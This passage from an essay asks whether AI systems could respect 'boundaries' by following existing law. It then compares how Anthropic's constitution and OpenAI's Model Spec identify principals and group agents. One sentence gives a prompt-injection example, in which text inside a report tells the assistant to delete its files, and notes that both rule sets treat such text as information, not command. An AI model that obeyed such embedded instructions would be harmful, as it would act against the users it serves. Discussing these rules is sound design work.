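In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Evan Miyazono suggests that AI systems could follow the boundaries that the law already protects. Some boundaries, such as a person's skin, seem natural, but others, such as property and the powers of a town, vary with local law and custom. Studying cause and effect will not reveal a correct version of these. Even bodily boundaries raise such questions. Miyazono asks when a fetus gets a boundary of its own, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol someone can serve a guest before it counts as a violation.

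Using existing law would make AI systems easier to deploy, because developers would not have to persuade everyone to accept new boundaries. People can also look up the law, challenge it in court and vote to change it. For the river report, laws on trade secrets, copyright, privacy and public records already settle much of what the assistant may do.

The law is less helpful when a group has no legal form, as with Debian, or has a misleading one. Laws also differ between countries, and some protect people badly. A government might make it a crime for a persecuted minority to keep its membership list private, and an AI that followed only legal boundaries would have no reason to respect the list's privacy.

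As a compromise, an AI system could use a rebuttable presumption like the one European competition law applies to parent companies. It would presume that a registered owner may release a document, and look further if there were signs that someone else makes the decision. It would then not have to investigate every group it deals with. The system would still need a reliable way to notice the exceptions, and a stricter rule for cases in which the law itself is unjust.

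### How developers' rules identify the parties

The leading AI companies have published rules on whose instructions their models should follow. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 names three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, operators (who build products with Claude), and users. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'.

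Both sets of rules identify parties mainly by their role, so a multinational company and a teenager can both be developers or operators. Neither requires the model to decide whether a company is a group agent. When the company is giving the instructions, this avoids a difficult question, because someone has already set up an account and accepted the developer's terms on the company's behalf.

The rules also separate who can give a model instructions from whose interests it should consider. If the river report contained a sentence telling the assistant to delete its files, both documents would have the model treat it as information, not as a command. Anthropic still asks Claude to care about the interests of people who are not its principals, and to weigh matters such as privacy and intellectual property. The Model Spec has rules on respecting privacy and creators' rights, staying within the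 scope users have agreed to, and limiting side effects.

Anthropic's constitution comes closest to a theory of group agency when it discusses Anthropic. It gives the final say on safety to the company's official decision-making processes. If a group of employees bypassed those processes, Claude should not treat their instructions as Anthropic's. French's account makes the same distinction between a company's decisions and those of employees who bypass its processes. The constitution also lets an operator give different users authority over different matters. For example, one user might control a project's design and another its budget.

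Neither document has similar guidance about groups outside the conversation. If an engineer at the paint company offered to send the report, the assistant would have reasons for caution under the rules on privacy and property, but those rules include no way to find out whether the engineer could speak for the company.
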